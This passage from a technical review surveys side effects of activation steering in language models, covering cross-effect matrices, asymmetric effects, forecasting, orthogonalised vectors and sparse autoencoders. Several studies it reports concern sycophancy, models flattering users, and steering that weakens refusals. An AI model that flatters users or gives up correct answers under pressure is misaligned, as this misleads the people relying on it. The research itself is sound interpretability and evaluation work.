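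Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used a wider range of tests. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and evaluated each steered model on 17 data sets. They summarised the side effects in a single number:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average runs over the data sets that the steering did not target. The formula treats improvements and declines alike, and it can hide a large change among many small ones. If steering moves one of 16 data sets by 40 points and leaves the other 15 alone, the entanglement is only 10.

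Reasoning changed the least, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, and in moral and political judgement. Entanglement in the worst-affected area exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two models. Individual declines in social behaviours reached 76%.

These side effects often differed between models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the given text made Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning. Side effects also differed between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods aimed at the other type of hallucination, unsupported factual claims, had opposite effects on contradictions of the given text. Side effects therefore depend on the specific vector and model, and can't be predicted from the steered concept alone.

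A better overall score can also hide unintended effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared pretrained and fine-tuned models under steering against social stereotypes. It reports that steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate metrics did not reveal this.

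### Steering and scoring 67 behaviours

Siu and colleagues steered a few behaviours and measured many, so for most pairs they could not compare how steering behaviour A affected behaviour B with the reverse. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used the same 67 behaviours for both steering and scoring. These included asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy, making minimal changes to code and declining borderline requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B (the last number is the parameter count in billions).

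For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and took the difference in mean activations at the last token. They steered at one layer near the middle of each model (layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28) by replacing h with

h′ = h + αn̄v

where v has length 1 and n̄ is the average length of the residual vector at that layer. The strength α is thus the size of the edit relative to the typical vector it changes.

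The choice of test prompts limits which side effects can appear. For example, a model has no occasion to show empathy when someone asks for a sorting function. Ong and colleagues used 16 prompts from each of six settings: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from −α to α, at which the text stayed coherent. They generated four responses to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. With 67 behaviours, 96 prompts and 20 responses per prompt, this came to about 128,000 responses per model.

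Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j against the strength of vector i. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the entry Mᵢⱼ of what they call the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying this entry by the width of the range of steering strengths gives the total change in score from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering. Steering only upwards from zero would produce roughly half that change.

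To separate real effects from noise, they tested whether each average slope differed from zero. Each matrix contains over 3,000 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce more than 150 false positives even if steering had no side effects. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limited the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%. They counted side effects only for the 52, 52 and 47 vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, but measured those effects on all 67 behaviours.

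| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pairs with opposite effects in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by the cosine between vectors | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

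A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change of 0.20 to 0.25 is modest on a four-point scale, but random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That control was small and used a single random seed. Rebuilding the matrices from two separate halves of the prompts gave similar rankings of the effects, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86. Effect sizes are comparable only within a model, because the ranges of steering strength differed greatly between models.

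Some side effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. The second effect is unsurprising, since a minimal answer has little room for examples. But such conflicts do not explain the matrix as a whole, because pairs of behaviours that almost never occurred together in unsteered text made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

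The slopes mostly miss how much normalisation weakens concepts orthogonal to the steering vector. This loss is the same for α and −α, so it has little effect on a straight line fitted across the whole range. At the steered layer, the loss would be no more than 0.5% on the Gemma models, where strengths were at most 0.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest strengths were 0.3 to 0.8, it could be 4% to 22%. The matrix therefore shows how the effects of steering in opposite directions differ, but underestimates general damage from large edits.

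### A common shift towards longer or shorter answers

If every vector had its own unrelated set of side effects, a small number of patterns could not summarise the matrix. In fact, one pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model. It has the form

Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how strongly vector i pushes along the pattern and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j responds. The pattern runs from terse to elaborate text. A push towards elaboration raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lowers punchiness and minimal answers. By a standard count of how many patterns carry comparable weight, each matrix has fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling.

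Ong and colleagues tested whether the main pattern arose because the judge gave longer responses higher scores. After they removed the part of each score that response length could predict, the pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance in the recalculated matrices. Similarities between the scoring instructions cannot explain the pattern either, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

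The pattern explained most of the total effect, but less than half of the change for 43% to 50% of the significant pairs. On the Gemma models, it also explained less than half of the total effect on safety behaviours. Correcting a vector for verbosity would therefore leave many side effects in place.

Such a pattern could come from contaminated vectors, if the prompts that expressed a behaviour also tended to call for fuller answers. It could also come from overlap with a direction for elaboration, or from a real dependence between the behaviour and answer length, since giving examples takes space.

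### Opposite effects in the two directions

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both effects were significant. They are unlikely to be noise, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half, both effects almost always kept their signs in each half.

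No symmetric measure can predict a reversal, where steering toward A raises B but steering toward B lowers A. The cosine between v_A and v_B is the same in either order, so a rule based on it makes the same prediction for both effects and cannot get both signs right. The two predictions can differ if the model reads each behaviour along a different direction from the one it writes. For example, suppose the model writes two behaviours along v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and later components read them along r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises the reading of its own behaviour by 1, but v_A also raises the reading of B by 0.5, while v_B lowers the reading of A by 0.5. The cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, so it predicts neither side effect.

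Asymmetry explains only part of the cosine's poor performance. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, and a symmetric measure can match only the symmetric part. The antisymmetric part made up 35% to 41% of these matrices' sum of squares, so an ideal symmetric measure could have captured roughly 60%, or somewhat less if the calculation left out each vector's effect on its own behaviour. The best measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23%, and they could identify the best measure for each model only after measuring the side effects in that model.

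Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering for unrelated purposes weakened a model's refusals. A common precaution is to check that a new vector has low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. In their data, this similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value is not evidence that a vector is safe.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found similar asymmetries in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each behaviour by a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. After removing one behaviour's subspace from the activations, they measured the change in the model's preference between two fixed responses on prompts for another behaviour. Removing the subspaces of some behaviours affected many other behaviours, but removing the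 subspaces of those other behaviours had little effect in return. Overlap between subspaces helped identify which pairs could interact, but poorly predicted how strongly they interacted.

Effects tended to be larger when a behaviour's subspace lay close to the directions most correlated with the model's choice between the two responses. This finding is less informative than it looks because Sharma and colleagues excluded those decision directions when calculating the overlaps, but left them in the subspaces they removed from the model. Removing a shared decision direction would change several behaviours at once, but the overlap score would not include that direction.

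### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix from unsteered text alone. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, recorded the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on, and had the judge score the responses. They then fitted a probe rⱼ, which predicts the judge's score for behaviour j from the later layer's activation, and a matrix W, which predicts the later layer's activation from the steered layer's. They fitted both by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

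If the later activation is roughly Wh plus a constant, adding αvᵢ to h changes it by αWvᵢ. The reading of probe rⱼ then changes by α times the dot product of Wvᵢ and rⱼ. Leaving out the constant factor gives the forecast:

M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩.

A positive value means that steering behaviour i should strengthen behaviour j, and a larger absolute value means a stronger predicted effect. The rule needs a steering vector only for behaviour i, so behaviour j can be one that nobody has managed to steer.

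The matrix W can reveal side effects that a comparison at the steered layer would miss. Suppose the steering vector for A is v_A = (1, 0) and the probe for B is r_B = (0, 1), so their dot product is zero. If the layers in between add 0.4 of the second direction for every unit of the first and otherwise leave the activation unchanged, then Wv_A = (1, 0.4), and the forecast for B is 0.4. When B is steered with v_B = (0, 1), the forecast for A is zero, because v_B passes through unchanged and its dot product with the probe r_A = (1, 0) is zero.

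To test the rule, the researchers treated each steered behaviour in turn as new and ranked its predicted effects on the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Predicting the effects from the cosine between steering vectors gave correlations of 0.14 to 0.28. Both results are far below the maximum that measurement noise would allow, which is 0.83 to 0.91.

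The forecast was more useful for predicting the sign of an effect. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. But the plain cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right on its own top tenth of pairs, and the difference from the forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. So the cosine carries information about signs, even though it explains little of the variance. The forecast's clear advantage is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector.

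A simpler predictor, the average effect of other vectors on a behaviour, identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. It works because some behaviours change easily whatever the experimenter steers. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. However, this predictor requires measurements from other steering experiments.

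Comparing the steering vector directly with the probes, without W, gave lower correlations, between 0.25 and 0.34. This suggests that the layers between the edit and the probes help determine the side effects, and that a linear map captures part of what those layers do. However, when Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviours, W made the forecast slightly worse on Gemma-3-12B.

Most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the true change in the later activation, the correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.45. When they fitted new linear readouts to the measured side effects, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 for steering vectors left out of the fitting. The later activation therefore contains much more linear information about how the steered model will behave than the original probes extract. A direction that detects a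 behaviour in ordinary text can be a poor predictor of that behaviour under steering.

### Judged behaviours and internal concepts

The cross-effect matrix measures changes in the model's text, not in its internal concepts. If steering towards analogies makes an answer simpler, steering may have changed the model's representation of simplicity, or the model may have written an analogy that the judge found easy to follow. Both would produce the same entry in the matrix. The study also covers only one layer per model and no model above 12 billion parameters.

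The scores depend on the judge as well. A second language model, from a different family, rescored part of the data and agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but agreement with a person was much weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's reached 0.70, the threshold set in advance, for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. Two language models can misread a scoring instruction in the same way, so their agreement does not show that the scores measure the named behaviours. The measured effects show that steering changed something in the text, but for many behaviours it is unclear whether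 the label describes what changed.

### Side effects of asking in words

If an ordinary instruction has the same side effect as a steering vector, a flaw in the vector probably isn't the whole explanation. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instructed three models using 12 style words common in research on conversational agents, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert". One of the three, Qwen3-8B, also judged whether each response showed a given quality more strongly than one written without a style instruction. A win rate of 50% would mean no effect. Responses from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness.

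This resembles the shift between terse and elaborate text that Ong and colleagues found, but it occurred without editing the activations. The models may have learned that brief writers tend to show less expertise, or short answers may leave less room to show it. The judge may also rate longer answers as more expert merely because they are longer. Asymmetry also appeared without steering vectors. In a later version of the study, with eight models, asking for helpfulness in everyday conversation made responses more outgoing, but asking for outgoing responses made them less helpful.

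Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost quality by adding a steering vector for it. In Llama-3-8B, adding a vector for expertise to a model told to be concise raised its win rate for expertise from 28% to 66%, but lowered its win rate for concision from 81% to 37%, making the responses less concise than those written without any style instruction. Asking for curiosity had made the same model less empathetic, but adding a vector for empathy raised the win rate for empathy from 44% to 82% and also raised the one for curiosity from 82% to 94%. Some side effects therefore seem to reflect a real conflict between two qualities, while a second intervention can correct others without weakening the requested quality.

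In preliminary experiments in 2024, Anthropic found that prompts could be about as imprecise as feature steering. A much larger comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured how strongly each method expressed a concept and how much it harmed fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Stronger interventions generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Methods with trained interventions tended to balance the two better than simple ones such as the difference in means.

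Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more harm overall. But steering's strength can be adjusted, so a user who accepts the added harm can express a concept more strongly than the prompt did. Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often persisted in these languages, but the side effects tended to get worse, with responses becoming less fluent and less relevant to the request.

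## Trials of more selective edits

Weakening an edit usually reduces both its side effects and its intended effect. A more selective edit would reduce the side effects without weakening the intended effect. Researchers have tried to build such edits by removing the overlap between vectors, avoiding directions that the model uses heavily, splitting a vector into parts, and training an intervention to leave certain attributes unchanged. Each method addresses a particular cause of side effects and can fail when they have a different cause.

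### Projecting out the overlap

If the vectors for behaviours A and B overlap, an experimenter can remove the shared part from the vector for A before steering with it:

v_A′ = v_A − (v_A · v_B / ‖v_B‖²) v_B.

The new vector is orthogonal to v_B, but whether the edit still affects B depends on how the model reads B. With the earlier directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), projecting w₂ out of w₁ leaves (0.64, −0.48). This edit does not affect a component that reads concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8). But the projection creates a side effect for a component with the readout (0, 1.25). The original edit did not change that component's reading, and the new one changes it by −0.6. Projection also shortens the vector to √(1 − c²) of its original length, where c is the cosine between the two vectors. At a cosine of 0.87, only about half the length remains.

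Even a perfect projection cannot stop later layers from inferring B from A. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a dependence. For each of three fictional characters, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents that gave the character two unrelated behaviours. One character explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Another loved owls and acacia trees, and the third studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After this training alone, the model almost never showed any of these behaviours itself.

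The researchers then computed a steering vector for the first behaviour of each pair. At some layers and strengths, it produced that behaviour in every response. The unsteered second behaviour appeared in up to 60% of responses for the owl character, 90% for the quantum character and 70% for the duck. After the researchers projected out the second behaviour's vector, the maximum rates were 70%, 80% and 60%. The study had only ten test questions per behaviour, so a change of ten points means little. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, so the second behaviour could still be induced after projection, but it is unclear whether projection made it rarer at a typical setting.

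A system prompt that asked only for the first behaviour also brought out the second, in 45% to 56% of responses on average. In a model without the document training, neither the prompts nor the steering vectors had this effect. The side effect therefore came from an association the model had learned, and a better vector would not have removed it. When Hahm and colleagues trained the model to make responses with the second behaviour less likely, later fine-tuning on the first no longer brought out the second. They tested this with fine-tuning, not steering, and had to know in advance which behaviour to remove.

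### Traits with a common axis

Projection has also had little success with associations that models pick up from ordinary text. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two models with 8 billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, along the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the original vectors with five adjusted versions. Some versions removed only part of the overlap, or removed it only from pairs with a high cosine. The strictest made all five vectors orthogonal at once. If the rows of a matrix D are the original vectors, each of length 1, this version is

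D′ = (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D

which gives D′D′ᵀ = I. Removing projections one after another also produces orthogonal vectors, but the result depends on the order.

Another language model scored the steered models' answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. A vector's effect on a trait was the trait's score under positive steering minus its score under negative steering. In the Llama model, the original openness vector had an effect of 3.1 points on openness and −3.5 on neuroticism. With the strictly orthogonal vectors, these effects were 2.9 and −3.0. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest unintended effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in the Llama model and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral model, while the intended effect hardly changed. This comparison may understate the benefit, because the largest of the four unintended effects can stay high while the other three shrink.

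Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broader social axis, on which openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion rise together while neuroticism falls. Making the vectors orthogonal cannot remove such an axis. If the axis is a vector s of length 1 in the space spanned by the five trait vectors, the squared dot products between s and the five adjusted vectors add up to 1. If the vectors share the axis equally, each still has a component of 1/√5, or about 0.45, along it.

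Removing shared components can also weaken or damage steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that strict orthogonality substantially reduced the intended effect, possibly because it pushed the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces. In the later experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the effect survived but fluency seemed to fall. For positive steering towards extraversion, the fluency score was 3.8 under one of the milder adjustments, compared with 4.9 in an earlier study, though differences between the two studies may explain part of the drop. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that training the trait vectors one after another greatly reduced the correlations between them and kept the text coherent at high steering strengths. However, the Big Five experiments show that steering one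 trait can still change others even when the correlation between their vectors is low.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Two behaviours can be so similar that their vectors overlap even when users want more of one and less of the other. Users want a model to correct a wrong answer after seeing evidence, but not to give up a correct answer just because they object, which is sycophancy. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced unsupported changes of answer by 33 percentage points. It also reduced justified corrections by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 49 when the user presented it as a personal claim.

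For steering, the researchers built one vector from the average change in activations after an objection and another from the average change after evidence. The cosine similarity between them was between 0.40 and 0.84, depending on the model and data set. Some of this similarity may come from the mere presence of a follow-up message, because the researchers computed both vectors by comparing a conversation that has one with a conversation that doesn't.

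Ma and colleagues tried 36 combinations of model, steering goal and type of component, all on the TruthfulQA data set. They called a result selective if unsupported changes did not increase and justified corrections increased with both ways of presenting the evidence. Removing from each vector the part that lay along the other raised the number of selective results from 5 to 10, so 26 combinations still failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number fell from 2 to 1.

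Projecting each vector out of the other has an odd geometric consequence. If the original vectors v_y (yielding) and v_u (updating) have length 1 and cosine c, the new ones have cosine −c, so they are not orthogonal to each other. Subtracting the new yielding vector from the new updating vector gives

(v_u − c v_y) − (v_y − c v_u) = (1 + c)(v_u − v_y)

which points the same way as v_u − v_y. When an edit combines the two vectors in equal and opposite amounts, projection therefore changes only the strength of the edit, and a weaker or stronger dose of the original would do the same.

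### Setting several traits at once

The best results for orthogonalisation come from Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. Their method controls several traits together, and it sets each trait to a chosen level where ordinary steering pushes every input by the same amount. If the columns of a matrix U are the steering vectors, the method splits an activation into

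h = Uz + r,  z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀh

where r is orthogonal to all the vectors. It then replaces the coordinates z with target values z*, which come from the averages of the positive and negative examples, and returns Uz* + r.

The method still changes coordinate j by adding a multiple of the original vector for trait j, but it calculates the amount to add differently. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the readouts (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give the two coordinates, so the other trait affects neither measurement. If the experimenter instead set the dot products with the two steering vectors one after the other, the second step would partly undo the first.

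The researchers tested pairs of traits on Llama-2-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They varied the strength of the second trait and measured how much the score for the first fluctuated. For ten highly correlated pairs, the score fluctuated by an average of 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method, or 45% less.

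Most of this improvement seems to come from setting levels rather than from making the coordinates independent. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were already almost orthogonal (cosine 0.03), yet the fluctuation in wealth-seeking still fell from 0.57 to 0.22. Setting the levels without orthogonal coordinates reduced it to 0.23. For the correlated combinations, this simpler method gave a fluctuation of 0.98 when the measured trait was set first and 0.36 when it was set second. Orthogonal coordinates made the order irrelevant, which helps when controlling both traits, but they did not reduce the fluctuation below the average for the two orders.

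Some interference also remained. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but it also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector in the ordinary way raised warmth only to 30, while the new method raised it to 43. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases. Ogasawara and colleagues found almost no training examples in the region that should have contained warm but unsycophantic answers, and think that many examples expressed both traits.

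Rotation is another way to combine vectors. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, show two problems with simply adding trait vectors. In one model, some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others, and the vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly cancelled, with a cosine of −0.45. Their method rotates the activation within the subspace spanned by the traits, and only at tokens where the activation points away from at least one desired trait. They report stronger and more balanced control than simple addition, with more coherent text. Like the previous method, it protects traits that the experimenter is already steering.

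The studies' results differ largely because they tested different things. Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether steering one trait disturbed another that they were also setting, whereas the experiments on fictional characters and personality found changes in behaviour that nobody was controlling. The type of test may also matter, since a multiple-choice score depends on the model's preference between two answers, while in free text an early change becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. Orthogonal coordinates are therefore useful for combining a few known traits, but they do little to prevent changes in other traits.

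### Avoiding heavily used directions

Projection requires a vector for each concept that needs protection. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, tried to protect all other features at once without naming them. Let h be the original activation, x the edited one and d the target direction, all rescaled to length 1. For another feature with direction f, the edit changes the activation's alignment by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all the other features gives the expected damage:

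E[(fᵀ(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ E[ffᵀ] (x − h) = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h).

The method, COAST, searches for the unit-length x that minimises this quantity while keeping its alignment with the target fixed at dᵀx = γ. The alignment is fixed because otherwise the least damaging edit would be to make no edit.

If Σ is the identity matrix, every direction is equally costly, and the best solution rotates h straight towards d. If some directions cost more than others, a longer edit can do less damage. This is easiest to see without the fixed length. To change the alignment with d by β, the best edit is then

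x − h = β Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

which has the same form as the steering vectors that Park, Choe and Veitch derived from the unembedding. Suppose d = (1, 0), β = 1 and Σ has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The direct edit (1, 0) has a damage of 1. The best edit is (1, −0.6), which is 17% longer but has a damage of only 0.64, because its second part offsets some of the disturbance.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so nobody can calculate E[ffᵀ] directly. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but the researchers would have to train one for every layer they edit, and adding up its features one by one ignores which of them occur together. Nguyen and colleagues use the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations instead. If h is a sum of feature directions fᵢ with strengths cᵢ, then

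E[hhᵀ] = Σᵢ E[cᵢ²] fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] fᵢfⱼᵀ

Here the Σ signs denote sums. The first part gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active, and the second accounts for features that occur together. The researchers estimated this matrix from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they edited.

Because of this choice, the method gives little weight to rare features, even those that are important when they appear. A feature that appears with strength 1 in one token out of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the weight of its direction. The matrix also describes the directions along which the model writes features, which can differ from those along which later components read them.

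In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between calculated damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for the weighting than it seems, because the data points came from steering at different strengths, and stronger steering lowers accuracy while increasing almost any measure of damage. Comparing the weighted method with the direct rotation tests the weighting itself. Across four models, their average accuracy differed by only about 0.3 points, and the weighted method was ahead in two. The researchers used a single optimisation step for speed, so a fuller search might show a larger benefit. The benchmarks also test general ability, so they would not detect a loss of politeness.

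### Splitting a vector into parts

When the contrasting prompts differ in several ways, the resulting vector mixes those differences. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried to separate them. For each activation from the positive texts, they found the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtracted it, which should cancel much of what the two tokens have in common. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 directions on the results of these subtractions, using about four directions to reconstruct each result.

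The researchers steered with each direction and had a language model describe the effect. They kept directions that were relevant to the positive texts, had the described effect on new instructions and did not duplicate one another. This left between two and seven of the 16, depending on the model, layer and data set. One data set contrasted answers to medical research questions with general instructions. On this data set, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary difference in means added a mix of topics, including immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The four directions the researchers kept mostly added text about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

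To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered responses to 128 instructions, had a judge name the main concept added to each response, and calculated the average similarity of the names. On the medical data, the difference in means scored 0.14 to 0.21 and the separated directions averaged 0.33 to 0.46. On a second data set, which contrasted unsafe with safe responses, the separated directions had the higher average in three of four cases. In the fourth, the difference in means was narrow and mostly represented cyberattacks.

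Part of the gain came from discarding bad candidates. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen differences between activations also improved consistency, though in most cases fewer directions survived and they were less consistent than those from the autoencoder. A consistent vector can still have side effects. A direction that always added cell biology and always made the text harder to read would score well on consistency.

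Sparse autoencoders trained on general text offer another way to find narrow directions, but they have done worse than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge scored how strongly each response expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoder features scored below even the difference in means.

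The choice of features may explain part of this result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the features that respond to a concept in the input often differ from those that produce it in the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. *AxBench* also did not score changes to specific unrelated concepts, so a method could do well on it while changing, say, the model's political opinions.

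### Changing one attribute of an entity

Factual knowledge allows a stricter test because the correct result of a selective edit is known in advance. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Paris and replaces part of the activation with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If this part encodes only the country, the model's answer for the country Paris is in should change to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there should still be French.

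The benchmark averages two rates: how often the chosen attribute takes its new value, and how often the other attributes keep their old ones. An intervention that does nothing scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so an average of 50% doesn't show that a method works. In the original experiments, on Llama-2-7B, the most successful method trained a subspace both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. A difference in means, by comparison, uses no information about other attributes.

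Later work improved on this method, but not by using sparse autoencoders. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to separate a city's country from its continent in GPT-2 small, a much older model. With four sets of sparse autoencoder features, they had difficulty matching the results from the model's individual neurons, and no set came close to a trained subspace. In *HyperDAS* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a second network to choose the token positions and the subspace for each attribute. Using Llama-3-8B, they reported the best results on *RAVEL* at the time.

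An intervention can fail this test without being flawed. Someone who believed that Paris was in Japan would also conclude that it was in Asia, but a model that draws the same conclusion loses points for isolation. A benchmark of this kind should therefore distinguish attributes that can vary independently from those that follow from one another. The trained subspaces are also not guaranteed to isolate attributes that were absent from training.

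### What a test of selectivity needs

A test should compare methods at settings where the intended effect is equally strong. Comparing them at the same α is misleading because projection can shorten a vector, so a method may seem safer only because its effect is weaker.

The researchers should also name the other concepts before they steer. The list should include concepts closely related to the target, such as justified corrections in a test of sycophancy, and concepts with no obvious connection to it. At least some should be concepts that the method neither steers nor learned to protect. The test prompts have to give each concept a chance to appear, and the researchers should test both positive and negative steering.

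Trials need to measure general abilities such as fluency, knowledge and reasoning separately, and compare them with those of the unsteered model in the same experiment. Otherwise a method might appear to preserve politeness and honesty only because the model has stopped giving meaningful answers.

Finally, the researchers should steer with several random directions of the same length at the same layer to measure how much damage comes from the size of the edit alone. But a random vector barely overlaps with any given feature, so it is a lenient control. Differences between randomly chosen activations, like those Hiramatsu and colleagues used to check their selection procedure, are a stricter control because they lie along directions the model uses.

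## Attempts to separate a layer into its features

Most attempts at selective editing require a person to name the concepts that an edit should leave alone. Researchers would not need such a list if they could split a layer's activation into all of its features. The model's components do not provide this split. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated features, and that some representations may span several layers. Researchers therefore try to learn the features from recorded activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder.

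### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. The first step, the encoder, computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b).

Each row of the matrix E is a readout, and the bias b sets how large a reading must be before it counts. Researchers often call the entries of z latents, to distinguish them from the model's own features. The second step, the decoder, computes

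ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these quantities on a very large number of activations to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ makes the code sparser but increases the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild h in infinitely many ways, because it has far more directions than h has dimensions. The directions are usually fixed at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the latents. Some newer versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent.

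### What a correct decomposition would offer

If the latents matched the model's features, an experimenter could set feature i to any level t with the edit

h′ = h + (t − zᵢ)dᵢ.

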